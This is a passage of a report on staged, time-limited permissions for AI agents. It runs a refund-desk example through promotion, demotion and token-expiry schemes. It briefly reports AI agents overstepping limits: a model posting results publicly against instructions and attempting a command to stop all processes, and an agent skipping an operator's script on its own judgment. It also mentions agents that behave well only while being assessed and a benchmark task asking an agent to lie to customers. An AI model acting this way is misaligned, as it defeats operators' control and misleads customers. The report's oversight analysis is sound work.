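# Staged and time-limited permissions for AI agents, and trust between operators

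## What a permission for an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI model together with its instructions, tools and memory, and it can take actions as well as produce text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes text, images, audio or video for people to use, from agentic AI, which connects to other software and can plan and act without a person stepping in. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced that guidance jointly with agencies from four other countries and named privilege escalation (an agent gaining authority that nobody meant it to have) and gaps in accountability among the risks.

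Organisations that run agents tend to hand over authority gradually, by granting permissions. A permission specifies which actions an agent may take, under what supervision, up to what limit and until when. A stage is one permission in an ordered series, each with less supervision, wider scope or a higher limit than the one before.

Suppose an online retailer puts an agent on its refund desk. At first the agent reads the complaint and the order and drafts a refund, which an employee checks and pays out. Later the retailer lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 itself, and later still up to $5,000. Anything above the limit still goes to an employee as a draft. In full, with invented figures for the daily totals and the duration, the three permissions look like this:

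| Stage | Scope | Supervision | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read orders and policy, draft refunds | An employee checks and pays every refund | The agent pays nothing itself | 30 days |
| 2 | The same, and pay refunds | An employee reviews payments each morning | $50 per refund, $1,000 a day | 30 days |
| 3 | The same as stage 2 | The same as stage 2 | $5,000 per refund, $20,000 a day | 30 days |

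The scope of a permission, its list of actions and resources, is harder to write than it looks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that a permission should name operations as well as tools and datasets. For example, it might let an agent read certain rows of a database but not change any. Even that may not be enough to control refunds, because a billing system that issues them may also grant account credits or free upgrades, which are worth about as much to the customer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a central danger for a support agent that needs human approval for larger refunds, since a series of small credits, each under the threshold, can add up to a large refund that nobody approved. It proposes attaching the approval rule to the effect,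 so that any action that gives away something of value triggers the rule, whichever tool the agent uses. This depends on labelling actions correctly, because the rule won't apply to a free upgrade that nobody has marked as a payment.

Small payments also add up. With only a limit of $50 per request, an agent that answers 400 requests overnight could pay out $20,000 before anyone arrives in the morning. The daily limit of $1,000 caps that loss. Exposure is the most harm an agent could do under a permission before something stops it. It depends partly on supervision, which affects how long a fault can run unnoticed. Exposure also includes harm other than lost money. For example, the stage 1 agent makes no payments but still reads customers' addresses.

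Supervision can come before or after an action, and the choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and ask for tighter control wherever the effect is permanent. Approval in advance is probably the safe option for a $5,000 refund, but it becomes less effective for a stream of $12 refunds, because people who are asked about every small step learn to click "allow" without reading. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, compares the problem with an attack on login systems in which the attacker sends so many approval prompts that the victim eventually accepts one.

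A standing permission covers whatever comes up while it lasts, and a just-in-time permission covers one task and ends with it. Tomašev and colleagues propose reserving standing permissions for routine, reversible work and using just-in-time permissions in settings such as hospitals and critical infrastructure. Either kind can expire automatically, at a set time or when a stated condition is no longer met, or someone can withdraw it early.

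With four parts in play, it is not always obvious which of two permissions is the larger. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers an exact test. Permission A lies within permission B, written A ⪯ B, if A is no more permissive than B on any dimension. It follows that B allows every request q that A allows:

{q : q satisfies A} ⊆ {q : q satisfies B}

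This is only a partial order, so some pairs of permissions can't be ranked. For example, a permission to pay up to $50 unsupervised and a permission to pay up to $5,000 with an employee's approval each time can't be ranked, because neither contains the other. A retailer that swaps them changes its agent's job without promoting or demoting it. In a proper ladder, each permission must contain the one below it, which is why the refund agent at stage 2 keeps the right to draft larger refunds.

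### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's permissions are separate from its abilities. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has two support-desk tasks that show the difference. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no connected tool can issue credits. In the other, company policy lets the agent offer a small credit, but the customer demands a refund so large that it needs approval from Finance, and no such approval exists. The agent lacks the ability in the first task and the permission in the second. A wrong reply in either task is a false statement that the credit has been issued, that the refund will be granted, or that the request has been passed to Finance. Removing a tool does not prevent an agent from promising what the tool would have done.

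In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) build a scheme for their employer, ExxonMobil, that rates each system from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Run one bounded task when someone calls it | Do the work and correct errors on the spot |
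| A2, "instructions on" | Give advice and propose steps | Decide, and carry out every action |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out multi-step work, subject to approval, reversibility or other safeguards | Supervise |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal by its own steps, some perhaps irreversible | Set goals and constraints beforehand, handle exceptions |
| A5, "mind off" | Make and execute decisions within a policy | Write the policy |

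Capability limits the level a system can receive, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it is not. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

Two of the company's own systems run one step below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It has C4 capability but works at A3, because unchecked repairs can corrupt downstream data. The other helps engineers who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, advice only, because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues say the two systems demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. The cases show that a company can apply the framework, but not that the lower setting prevented any harm.

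On this scale, the refund agent that only drafts is at A2. The $50 agent fits A3 if a small cap and a morning review count as safeguards. The $5,000 agent looks more like A4, although it differs from the $50 agent in only two numbers. The scale's five levels don't separately specify amounts or dates, so a label such as "A3" is useful shorthand in a governance meeting but doesn't replace writing out the permission.

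Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, had approached the matter from the user's side. For them autonomy is how far the designers of an agent mean it to work without its user, and it is a decision, not a by-product of ability: with the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build five different agents. Each level takes its name from the user's role:

- As **operator**, the user plans and steers, and the agent helps on request.
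- As **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- As **consultant**, the user supplies preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
- As **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or needs sign-off on a consequential step.
- As **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

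*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts all five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

These names mean different things in different schemes. "Operator" in that scheme means the user of an agent with very little autonomy, while Zheng and colleagues call a C3 agent a "junior operator". In this report, an operator is always the organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes and answers for what it does. "Consultant" can refer to either the user or the AI. Feng and colleagues use it for a user who advises while the agent leads, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, also includes one in which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person invokes it.

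### The parties, and who is asking

A refund involves four parties. The developer trained the underlying model and may never see the order. The retailer is the operator. The user is whoever makes the request, such as a customer in a chat window or an employee clearing a backlog. Feng and colleagues also count other AI agents as possible users, so the user could be another company's purchasing agent. The fourth party is the owner of the system the agent acts on, such as the payment firm that moves the money. This owner has its own rules about whose instructions it accepts, and is sometimes the retailer itself.

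*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a refund case in which an agent acts on behalf of a support representative and may do only what both of them are permitted to do. If the representative may refund up to $200 and the agent up to $5,000, the agent may refund up to $200 on her behalf.

An operator's instructions can also conflict with customers' interests. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator instructs the agent to hide refund refusals by telling customers that Finance has their request, when nobody has sent it there. An agent that follows the instruction fails the task. A transcript in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows a less clear-cut case. An agent authorized to refund up to $500 correctly refers an $899 refund to a billing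 administrator and logs the case. In the same reply, it tells the customer that it skipped the "retention script", which it calls an unfair way to treat someone who had paid for a broken feature. The agent kept to its spending limit, but such a limit does not affect which other instructions an agent follows.

Before a system can apply any limit to a request, it has to establish who sent it. Authentication is checking who is asking, and authorisation is deciding what that party may do. A refund desk needs both for the customer and for the agent. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade agents' work, includes a refund agent whose rules cover the customer's side. The agent must verify who the customer is, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility before any money moves, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate if the customer is not eligible. Verifying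 the customer is authentication, and confirming eligibility is authorisation. Both checks are needed because a customer can prove her identity and still have missed the return deadline.

Practice is looser on the agent's side. NIST reports that employees commonly let agents use their logins, which leaves a gap in accountability because an agent can then pass for the employee. A static access key is little better, since anyone who obtains it can use it. NIST advises giving every agent its own identifier and credentials and binding them to the person or system that operates it.

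How to do that remains partly open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. They limit the initial project to agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, which postpones the hardest case for trust between operators, where one company must judge an agent that another company runs. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of the public comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and still invites more.

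### What an employer relies on

Spending limits and second signatures are old controls that work with human staff partly because other safeguards support them. Shajari, an independent researcher, lists professional judgement, supervision, separation of duties, performance incentives, professional obligations, and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. Some of these have software equivalents. Separation of duties can become an independent approval, and a written procedure can become a rule that a program enforces. But an agent has no career or professional duty, and an employer cannot assume that it will recognise the occasional case in which a permitted refund is a bad idea. An agent is also not limited, as a clerk is, to a few dozen refunds a day.

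This argument is based on how institutions work rather than on measurement. Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful about incentives. They expect reputation to become a valuable asset that gives agents an economic reason to behave reliably, because a damaged reputation would cut their future earnings. That seems right for the company that collects the earnings, but whether the incentive affects the agent depends on how the company then changes the model and its instructions.

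Software also differs from a clerk in three ways that affect the permission. First, an operator can copy it. A hundred copies of the stage 2 agent, each with its own daily total of $1,000, can pay out $100,000 a day while each stays within its permission. Second, a developer or operator can update it. Shajari points out that the model, prompt, tools or memory may change while the credentials and earlier authorisations stay in place, so a permission the retailer gave after watching one version can pass to a version it has never watched. Third, many operators can run the same version at once. A flaw found in one retailer's refunds is then probably present in the others' too, but the evidence is in the logs of the retailer that found it.

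## How an agent is moved up or down between stages

The retailer's three permissions each last 30 days, and none includes a rule for what happens next. To let the refund agent pay refunds instead of only drafting them, the retailer needs a rule for promotion, which moves an agent to a stage with more authority. It also needs a rule for demotion, which moves the agent to a stage with less, in case it has to withdraw the power to pay. Published schemes tend to describe the stages carefully but the moves between them loosely. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act alone within a policy. It bases progress through the stages on demonstrated reliability but gives no figure for the reliability required. Its example, an agent that answers customers' email,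 is an illustration rather than a trial.

### One promotion rule in full

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), of the company Pheo, write out the rule for moving an agent between stages. They describe an agent that learns a professional's way of working from her corrections. Each of the agent's skills has its own state, so it can work alone at one task while still being limited to drafts at another.

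| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Take in records of people at work, produce nothing | Guides |
| L0, sandbox | Draft in isolation | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Produce output that is on its way to execution | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill under continuous monitoring | Steps in when an exception arises |

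The refund agent at stage 1 is in state L1 for refunds, because an employee checks each one before any money moves. Promotion to L2 would let the agent pay refunds itself. The states don't specify dollar amounts, so the retailer would still have to add its $50 and $1,000 limits, and the agent would still be in L2 when the limit later rose to $5,000 per refund.

An agent leaves the observing state when a person authorises it after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on how often reviewers have to correct the agent. For each output x, c(x) is 1 if a person corrected it and 0 if not. The correction rate of a window W, a fixed number of consecutive outputs of one skill, is the share of them that needed correcting:

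ρ(W) = (1/|W|) · Σ c(x), summed over all outputs x in W

The windows used for promotion do not overlap. For the current window, Wₜ, Weber and Taneja set these tests:

- C1, net improvement: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
- C2, low residual correction: the correction rate is at or below a threshold, ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ.
- Q1, the scorer gate: a set proportion of the outputs reach a minimum score from an automatic quality scorer. An operator that has no validated scorer skips this test.

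Passing the tests does not promote the agent. A person must also authorise the move, and the system records that authorisation.

The paper sets the interval at three windows but gives no other values for the rule, so the retailer has to choose the rest. Suppose it uses windows of 100 refunds and a threshold of 3 per cent, and has no scorer. Reviewers correct 9 refunds in the first window, then 6, 4 and 2, and the correction rate stays at 2 per cent after that.

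| Window | Correction rate | C1: lower than three windows earlier? | C2: at most 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 2 | 6% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 3 | 4% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 4 | 2% | Yes, 2 < 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | Yes, 2 < 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 2% | Yes, 2 < 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 2% | No, 2 is not below 2 | Yes |

After 400 refunds the agent passes both tests, and a manager can sign off. If she waits for another 300 refunds, the agent no longer qualifies because it fails in window 7, even though it makes no more mistakes in that window than it did in window 4.

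C1 measures improvement, which is a problem for agents that are already good because they have little room to improve. An agent that has made no mistakes from the start cannot meet C1 until it makes one, because its correction rate in the current window must be lower than its rate three windows earlier, and both are zero. With correction rates of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 per cent, the agent qualifies in window 8, three windows after its only error.

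Weber and Taneja presumably had in mind an agent that starts badly and learns, and for such an agent, meeting C1 is useful evidence that the corrections are working. C1 could be fixed with a small change, requiring only that the rate be no higher than it was three windows earlier. The flawless agent and the steady one would then pass, while an agent whose rate had risen from 1 per cent to 3 per cent would still fail.

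C2 has a different weakness in that it counts every correction equally. Two corrections in 100 could mean two misspelt names or two fraudulent claims that the agent was ready to pay in full. A low correction rate can also come from luck in a short window or, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, from reviewers who have stopped checking.

Demotion, unlike promotion, needs nobody's approval. The system moves a skill down when its correction rate exceeds a demotion threshold, or when the requests look too unlike those the agent has handled before. This makes sense for refunds, because an unnecessary demotion takes some employee time, while a late one loses money that the retailer may not get back. If the retailer sets the demotion threshold at 5 per cent, an agent with 6 corrections in its last 100 refunds immediately loses the power to pay them. To regain it, the agent has to meet the whole promotion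 rule again and get a new authorisation. The gap between the 3 per cent threshold for promotion and the 5 per cent threshold for demotion also keeps an agent near the boundary from switching back and forth.

However, the correction rate means something different after promotion. At L1 an employee looks at every refund, but at L2 people step in only for exceptions, so a wrong refund that nobody looked at counts as needing no correction. The rate can therefore drop on the day of the promotion because people check less, and the automatic demotion depends on that rate. The retailer's morning review would fix this for the $50 agent if someone does check every payment.

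A correction rate can rise because the agent has got worse, because the professional's own method has changed, or because the scoring criteria have changed. Weber and Taneja distinguish these causes, and each calls for a different response. If the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, corrections will jump the next morning even though the agent is the same. Demotion is still a sensible first step, since the refunds are wrong whatever the cause, but fixing the problem requires a new instruction rather than 400 more supervised cases.

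The paper's pilot tests almost none of this. One AI model wrote answers to between 40 and 60 prompts per condition, and another graded them on six qualities, such as whether an answer gave a realistic next step. The mean score was 0.717 when the first model could only look things up in an expert's material, and 0.957 after the researchers turned that material into structured guidance. When the topic of the prompts changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja offer these figures as an illustration and report no confidence intervals or significance tests. No skill changed state in the pilot, and all the scoring took place before any person had corrected an answer. The results give some support to the idea that a monitor can notice a fall in quality, but none to C1, C2 or the demotion trigger.

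### Weeks, scores and signatures

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), agents rise through an organisation as employees do. An Intern reads and reports. A Junior proposes actions and carries them out once a person has approved. A Senior acts and then notifies someone, and a Principal works alone within a domain. Automatic refunds within limits are among the Alliance's examples of Senior work. The requirements grow with each promotion:

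| Promotion to | Time at the level below | Accuracy | Security checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | None set | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Technical owner, business owner |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, and penetration testing | The same, and the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, and adversarial testing | The same, and the risk committee |

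To move up, an agent must also have had no critical incidents at its current level, and someone has to show that it has been worth having. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced in April that it had acquired the framework, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026). The Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses the same four levels in a wider governance scheme.

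AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, uses a running score to move agents between four tiers. The system rates the agent's last 50 actions from 0 to 100. Accuracy makes up 25 per cent of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20 per cent each, and efficiency 15 per cent. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, T1, however well it did in testing, and can only read and list there. T2 adds writing, with human approval for high-risk actions. T3, which starts at a score of 71, lets the agent execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review. T4, which starts at 91, gives full access with an audit afterwards.

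To move up to a tier, the agent must keep its score at least 5 points above that tier's floor for the whole window of 50 actions. It drops back down when its score falls to the floor. It therefore enters T3 at 76 and leaves it at 71. The 5-point gap serves the same purpose as the gap between the retailer's 3 and 5 per cent.

With these weights, an agent that scored zero on safety and full marks on everything else would have 80 points, well within T3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum score for safety. If an agent falls below it, the system immediately moves the agent down and also reinstalls the last version known to be stable. Rejections by the operator's staff limit the safety score, so if they reject 30 per cent of the actions an agent proposes, it cannot score above 70.

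With 4 corrections in 100, the refund agent fails Weber and Taneja's C2 at the retailer's threshold, but reviewers accept 96 per cent of its drafts, which is enough for the Alliance's step from Junior to Senior. With 2 in 100, it would still fall short of the 99 per cent required for Principal. The flawless agent that C1 holds back would meet the accuracy requirement in both of the other designs.

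The Alliance and AWS also measure experience differently. The Alliance counts weeks, and four weeks might include 30 refunds or 30,000. AWS counts actions and sets no minimum time, so an agent that answers 400 requests overnight goes through at least eight windows before staff arrive in the morning. A careful operator would probably want a minimum for both time and actions. More cases make the estimate of the error rate more reliable, and a longer period exposes the agent to conditions it wouldn't meet in one busy night, such as the returns that follow a holiday sale.

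The sources disagree most about who decides. The Alliance names the people who must sign. Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise the move but don't say who. AWS describes no signature. When the score has held up for long enough, the system removes the policy that blocked the agent from writing or executing, so an agent could reach full access without anyone having decided that it should. AWS does have other safeguards. A single unauthorised tool call during adversarial tests stops the release of a new version, and an operator can block every tool with one command. These measures stop an agent that has visibly gone wrong, but they don't make anyone consider whether an agent should move to the next stage, as a signature does. It may be better to leave a competent agent at its current stage, as ExxonMobil did with the one that advises on well equipment.

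The Alliance is less specific about demotion. Its *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* says there are explicit demotion gates at every level, but the framework's main description gives a definite trigger only for a Principal, which moves down automatically after any "significant incident", a term it does not define. A company would have to define the term before an incident happens, because afterwards the people who approved the promotion will have a reason to decide that the incident was not significant.

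There is little evidence that any of this works. AWS reports no trial. The Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then four as a Junior, with people approving more than 95 per cent of its recommendations unchanged. The account ends before the riskier stages, in which the agent acts without approval. An agent that behaves well only while it is being assessed could also satisfy all of these rules.

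### Whether a stage belongs to the agent or to the task

Both the Alliance and AWS assign a level to the whole agent. Suppose the retailer's agent also looks up delivery dates, and 45 of its last 50 actions were delivery queries that it answered perfectly. Under AWS's score, those answers raise the agent's tier and with it the agent's authority to issue refunds, even though it has issued few. Weber and Taneja avoid this by promoting each skill separately.

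Their method is slow for rarely used skills, though, because each skill needs its own 400 cases before its first possible promotion. A skill that comes up twice a month would take more than 16 years to collect them. Something also has to sort each request into the right skill. A request for a replacement "or my money back" falls under two skills, and a wrong choice could route a refund through the one with the looser state. A workable compromise would be to keep separate records for the few actions that move money or change accounts, and one record for everything else.

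Singapore's government has taken a looser approach. The first version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to introduce agents gradually. They can start with trained users, more secure tools or lower-risk internal systems. IMDA sets no test for when to go further, so each organisation decides for itself. These stages depend more on how an agent is used than on the agent itself. The same agent, with the same record, might serve the retailer's experienced staff in March and all of its staff in June.

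Version 1.5, published in May, adds that organisations should define which changes to an agent trigger a review. One of its company cases shows different permissions for different kinds of action. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at Tencent use, can read files without asking. An approval to edit files lasts for one session. An approval to run a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the computer, is permanent for that project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the engineer has to approve it again. This works like a demotion for a single action and requires no score or history of the agent's performance.

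In another case from IMDA's collection, Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent gets safer and more reliable, but the published account includes no promotion test and no figure for how safe the agent would have to be. Without a figure, the check is likely to end when the employees are needed elsewhere, or it may never end.

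### An outside judge

In all of these designs, the organisation that stands to gain from a promotion also decides on it. For self-driving cars in California, a state regulator made that decision. In 2023 the Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a driver on board, for testing without one, and for deployment to the public. Each permit belonged to a company, which had to state the conditions in which its cars would drive themselves.

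On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but left its permit for testing with a driver in force.

That was a demotion by two steps, and it applied to all of Cruise's cars in the state, although only one had been in the accident. Demoting them all is reasonable if the cars share their software, and the same would be true of a hundred copies of a refund agent. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason shows a limit of outside judges. A regulator can overrule a company about its permits, but it still learns much of what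 happened from that company.

### A developer's pause

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to one of its models and partly restored it within a few months. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which the company built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use under monitoring, but then saw unwanted behaviour that its tests before deployment had not caught. For example, the model was told to post the results of a benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions and published them on a public code site.

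OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but several other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which the pause could not undo. Demotion limits only future harm, which is another reason to set the first stage according to exposure.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and trained the model to do better. Earlier controls checked one action at a time, but a new monitor reviews the whole course of the model's work and can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI's stated reason for the change is that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A correction rate has the same problem because it averages over single outputs. If twenty small account credits each pass review, they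 count as twenty successes, however large their total.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then returned the model to limited internal access, the same stage as before the pause. It observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing the report.

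Replaying known failures is useful as a promotion test because the cases are real. A retailer whose agent had paid out on forged receipts would do well to test it on forged receipts before letting it pay again. But a replay shows little about new failures, and new failures had caused the pause. The report gives no counts, and a replay does not always lead the model to attempt the same action again. "Low severity" is also ambiguous. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had the power to stop on its machine, but it timed out and did no harm. The result was minor, but the event looks more serious given what the model tried to do, so a demotion rule should specify whether it judges actions by their results or by what the model attempted.

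### Permission that grows by habit

Many agents get more authority without any rule granting it, because their users stop requiring them to ask for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default the user has to approve each action, but she can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

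Interruptions also increased. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between the user's messages. More experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. It concludes that they are not necessarily giving up oversight.

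That is plausible, but the figures do not show that the users' trust was warranted, because they record what people allowed and not how those actions turned out. An auto-approved session in which the agent deleted the wrong file unnoticed counts the same as one in which it did everything right. The increase in interruptions is also only weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with auto-approval even if users watched no more closely. People also interrupt for ordinary reasons. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and in another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

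Anthropic mentions that auto-approval may also rise because some users are adjusting the default settings to their taste. Selection probably contributes too, since people whose early sessions went badly are less likely to reach 750 sessions, and those who remain had better luck or easier tasks. The data on experience also come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, where they can often test a result and undo it. They don't show that a retail clerk who has approved 750 refunds is ready to let the agent issue refunds without approval.

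One of Anthropic's findings comes closer to what a promotion rule needs, because it covers both how well the agent performed and how much freedom it had. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these are averages for employees of the company that makes the agent, and an agent can complete a task successfully and still cause damage along the way.

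By the summer, users had gone much further in informally promoting their agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allowed some commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

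Anthropic responded by changing the default for new sessions on several of its plans. From August 14, an automated checker reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Anthropic justifies the change with its own experiment, in which paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands and the checker caught 89 per cent. For a user who had been approving every action herself, the change promotes her agent regardless of her own experience with it. An agent can also be demoted within a session. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, an agent that cannot make progress goes back to asking the user for approval.

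## Expiry, renewal and withdrawal of a permission

The refund agent's permission to pay up to $50 expires after 30 days unless the retailer renews it. The retailer can also withdraw it sooner, which security engineers call revocation. Someone has to notice a problem and act on it to withdraw the permission, but it expires automatically even if that person is away.

Thirty days is a long time for an agent that can pay 400 refunds in a night, so a careful retailer keeps the 30-day permission on its own server. It gives the agent a series of short-lived tokens, each for one job, rather than a key that works for 30 days.

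### From request to lapse

A token is a piece of signed data that a program presents to gain access, as a visitor presents a day pass. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe how OAuth, a widely used standard, produces one. The owner of a resource gives consent, an authorisation server issues a token that records the scope and duration of that consent, and the program presents the token to the server that holds the resource. Badman and Kosinski (2026), in *What is just-in-time access?*, a guide from IBM, add the checks before and after. For a single $40 refund, with invented details, the sequence could run like this:

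1. The agent's software requests access to the payment system for a $40 refund on order 7316.
2. It presents a cryptographic certificate to prove which agent it is, so that a stolen password alone is not enough.
3. The authorisation server checks the retailer's policy: the 30-day permission is still in force, the amount is under $50, and the day's total is under $1,000.
4. The server issues a token for one refund of up to $40 on that order, valid for five minutes.
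5. The payment system checks the token's signature, order, amount and time, and pays.
6. After five minutes the payment system stops accepting the token, whether or not the agent has used it. A log keeps the whole exchange.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) discusses SPIFFE, a system that inspects a running process before certifying it. The certificate in step 2 shows that a trusted process is making the request, but not what the process will do next. An agent that has been fooled by a forged receipt still has a valid certificate.

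Tokens can also go out of date because, as Ibrahim and Li point out, their contents are fixed once the server has issued them. If the retailer halves the refund limit at 10:01, a token from 10:00 still carries the old limit, and a payment system that checks only the token will accept it until 10:05. Short token lifetimes keep this delay small. Ibrahim and Li would eliminate it by evaluating conditions at every request, with terms such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". However, the agent can then do nothing while the service that evaluates those terms is down.

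### Just-in-time access and standing permissions

Badman and Kosinski argue that people usually think of a minimal permission as one with a narrow scope and forget that it should also be limited in time. An administrator who needs a database a few times a month can often reconfigure it at any time, and for most of the month only a thief would have a use for that standing permission. A system can replace it with just-in-time access by lending out a shared account and then changing its password, by creating an account for one task and then deleting it, or by briefly raising the privileges of an ordinary account. For agents, they recommend a token that works for only one task, with a new token issued for the next.

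According to IBM, 32 per cent of the incidents its response team handled last year involved the abuse of valid accounts. That makes it sensible to remove idle permissions, but IBM sells products for removing them, and the figure does not compare companies that use just-in-time access with companies that don't.

"Just in time" also means something different for an agent than for an employee. An employee can wait for a manager to approve sensitive access, but software that makes thousands of requests a day needs a policy that approves them automatically, so the agent can get tokens at any time. Just-in-time access therefore works well against a thief who has copied one token, but it does little against an agent that has itself gone wrong, because the policy will grant that agent a new token for the next bad refund. Protection against such an agent has to come from the longer permission behind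 the tokens, with its daily cap and morning review.

People who decide on each permission individually tend to do so less over time. Approving a permission prompt in Claude Code grants a just-in-time permission for one command, and clicking "don't ask again" turns it into a standing one. The 62 per cent that Anthropic reported in August 2026 counts anyone who had ever clicked "don't ask again" or bypassed the prompts, so it does not show how many loose permissions were in force at any one time.

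Nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules that allowed almost any command. About 5 per cent of users allowed every command outright, and another 43 per cent allowed a programming language such as Python, in which a program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, possibly because nearly all the commands were safe. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent put to them, so they evidently read some requests. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17 per cent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That decline suggests fatigue, at least among people who were not working on their own code.

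Anthropic's automated checker suspends the user's broadest permission rules while it is on. The rules stay in her settings and apply again as soon as she switches to another mode, so a permission she granted in a hurry in March could return in October. An approval that expired at the end of the day would probably spare her most of the interruptions without that risk.

### What a shorter life is worth

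The value of a short-lived token depends on how fast the agent can do harm and how long the operator takes to stop it:

exposure = action rate × harm per action × min(remaining life of the token, time to detect misuse and withdraw)

Suppose the refund agent has no daily cap and pays 40 refunds an hour, all of them wrong, at $50 each. It loses $2,000 an hour.

| Remaining life of the token | Time to detect and withdraw | Exposure |
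|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Over 24 hours | $48,000 |
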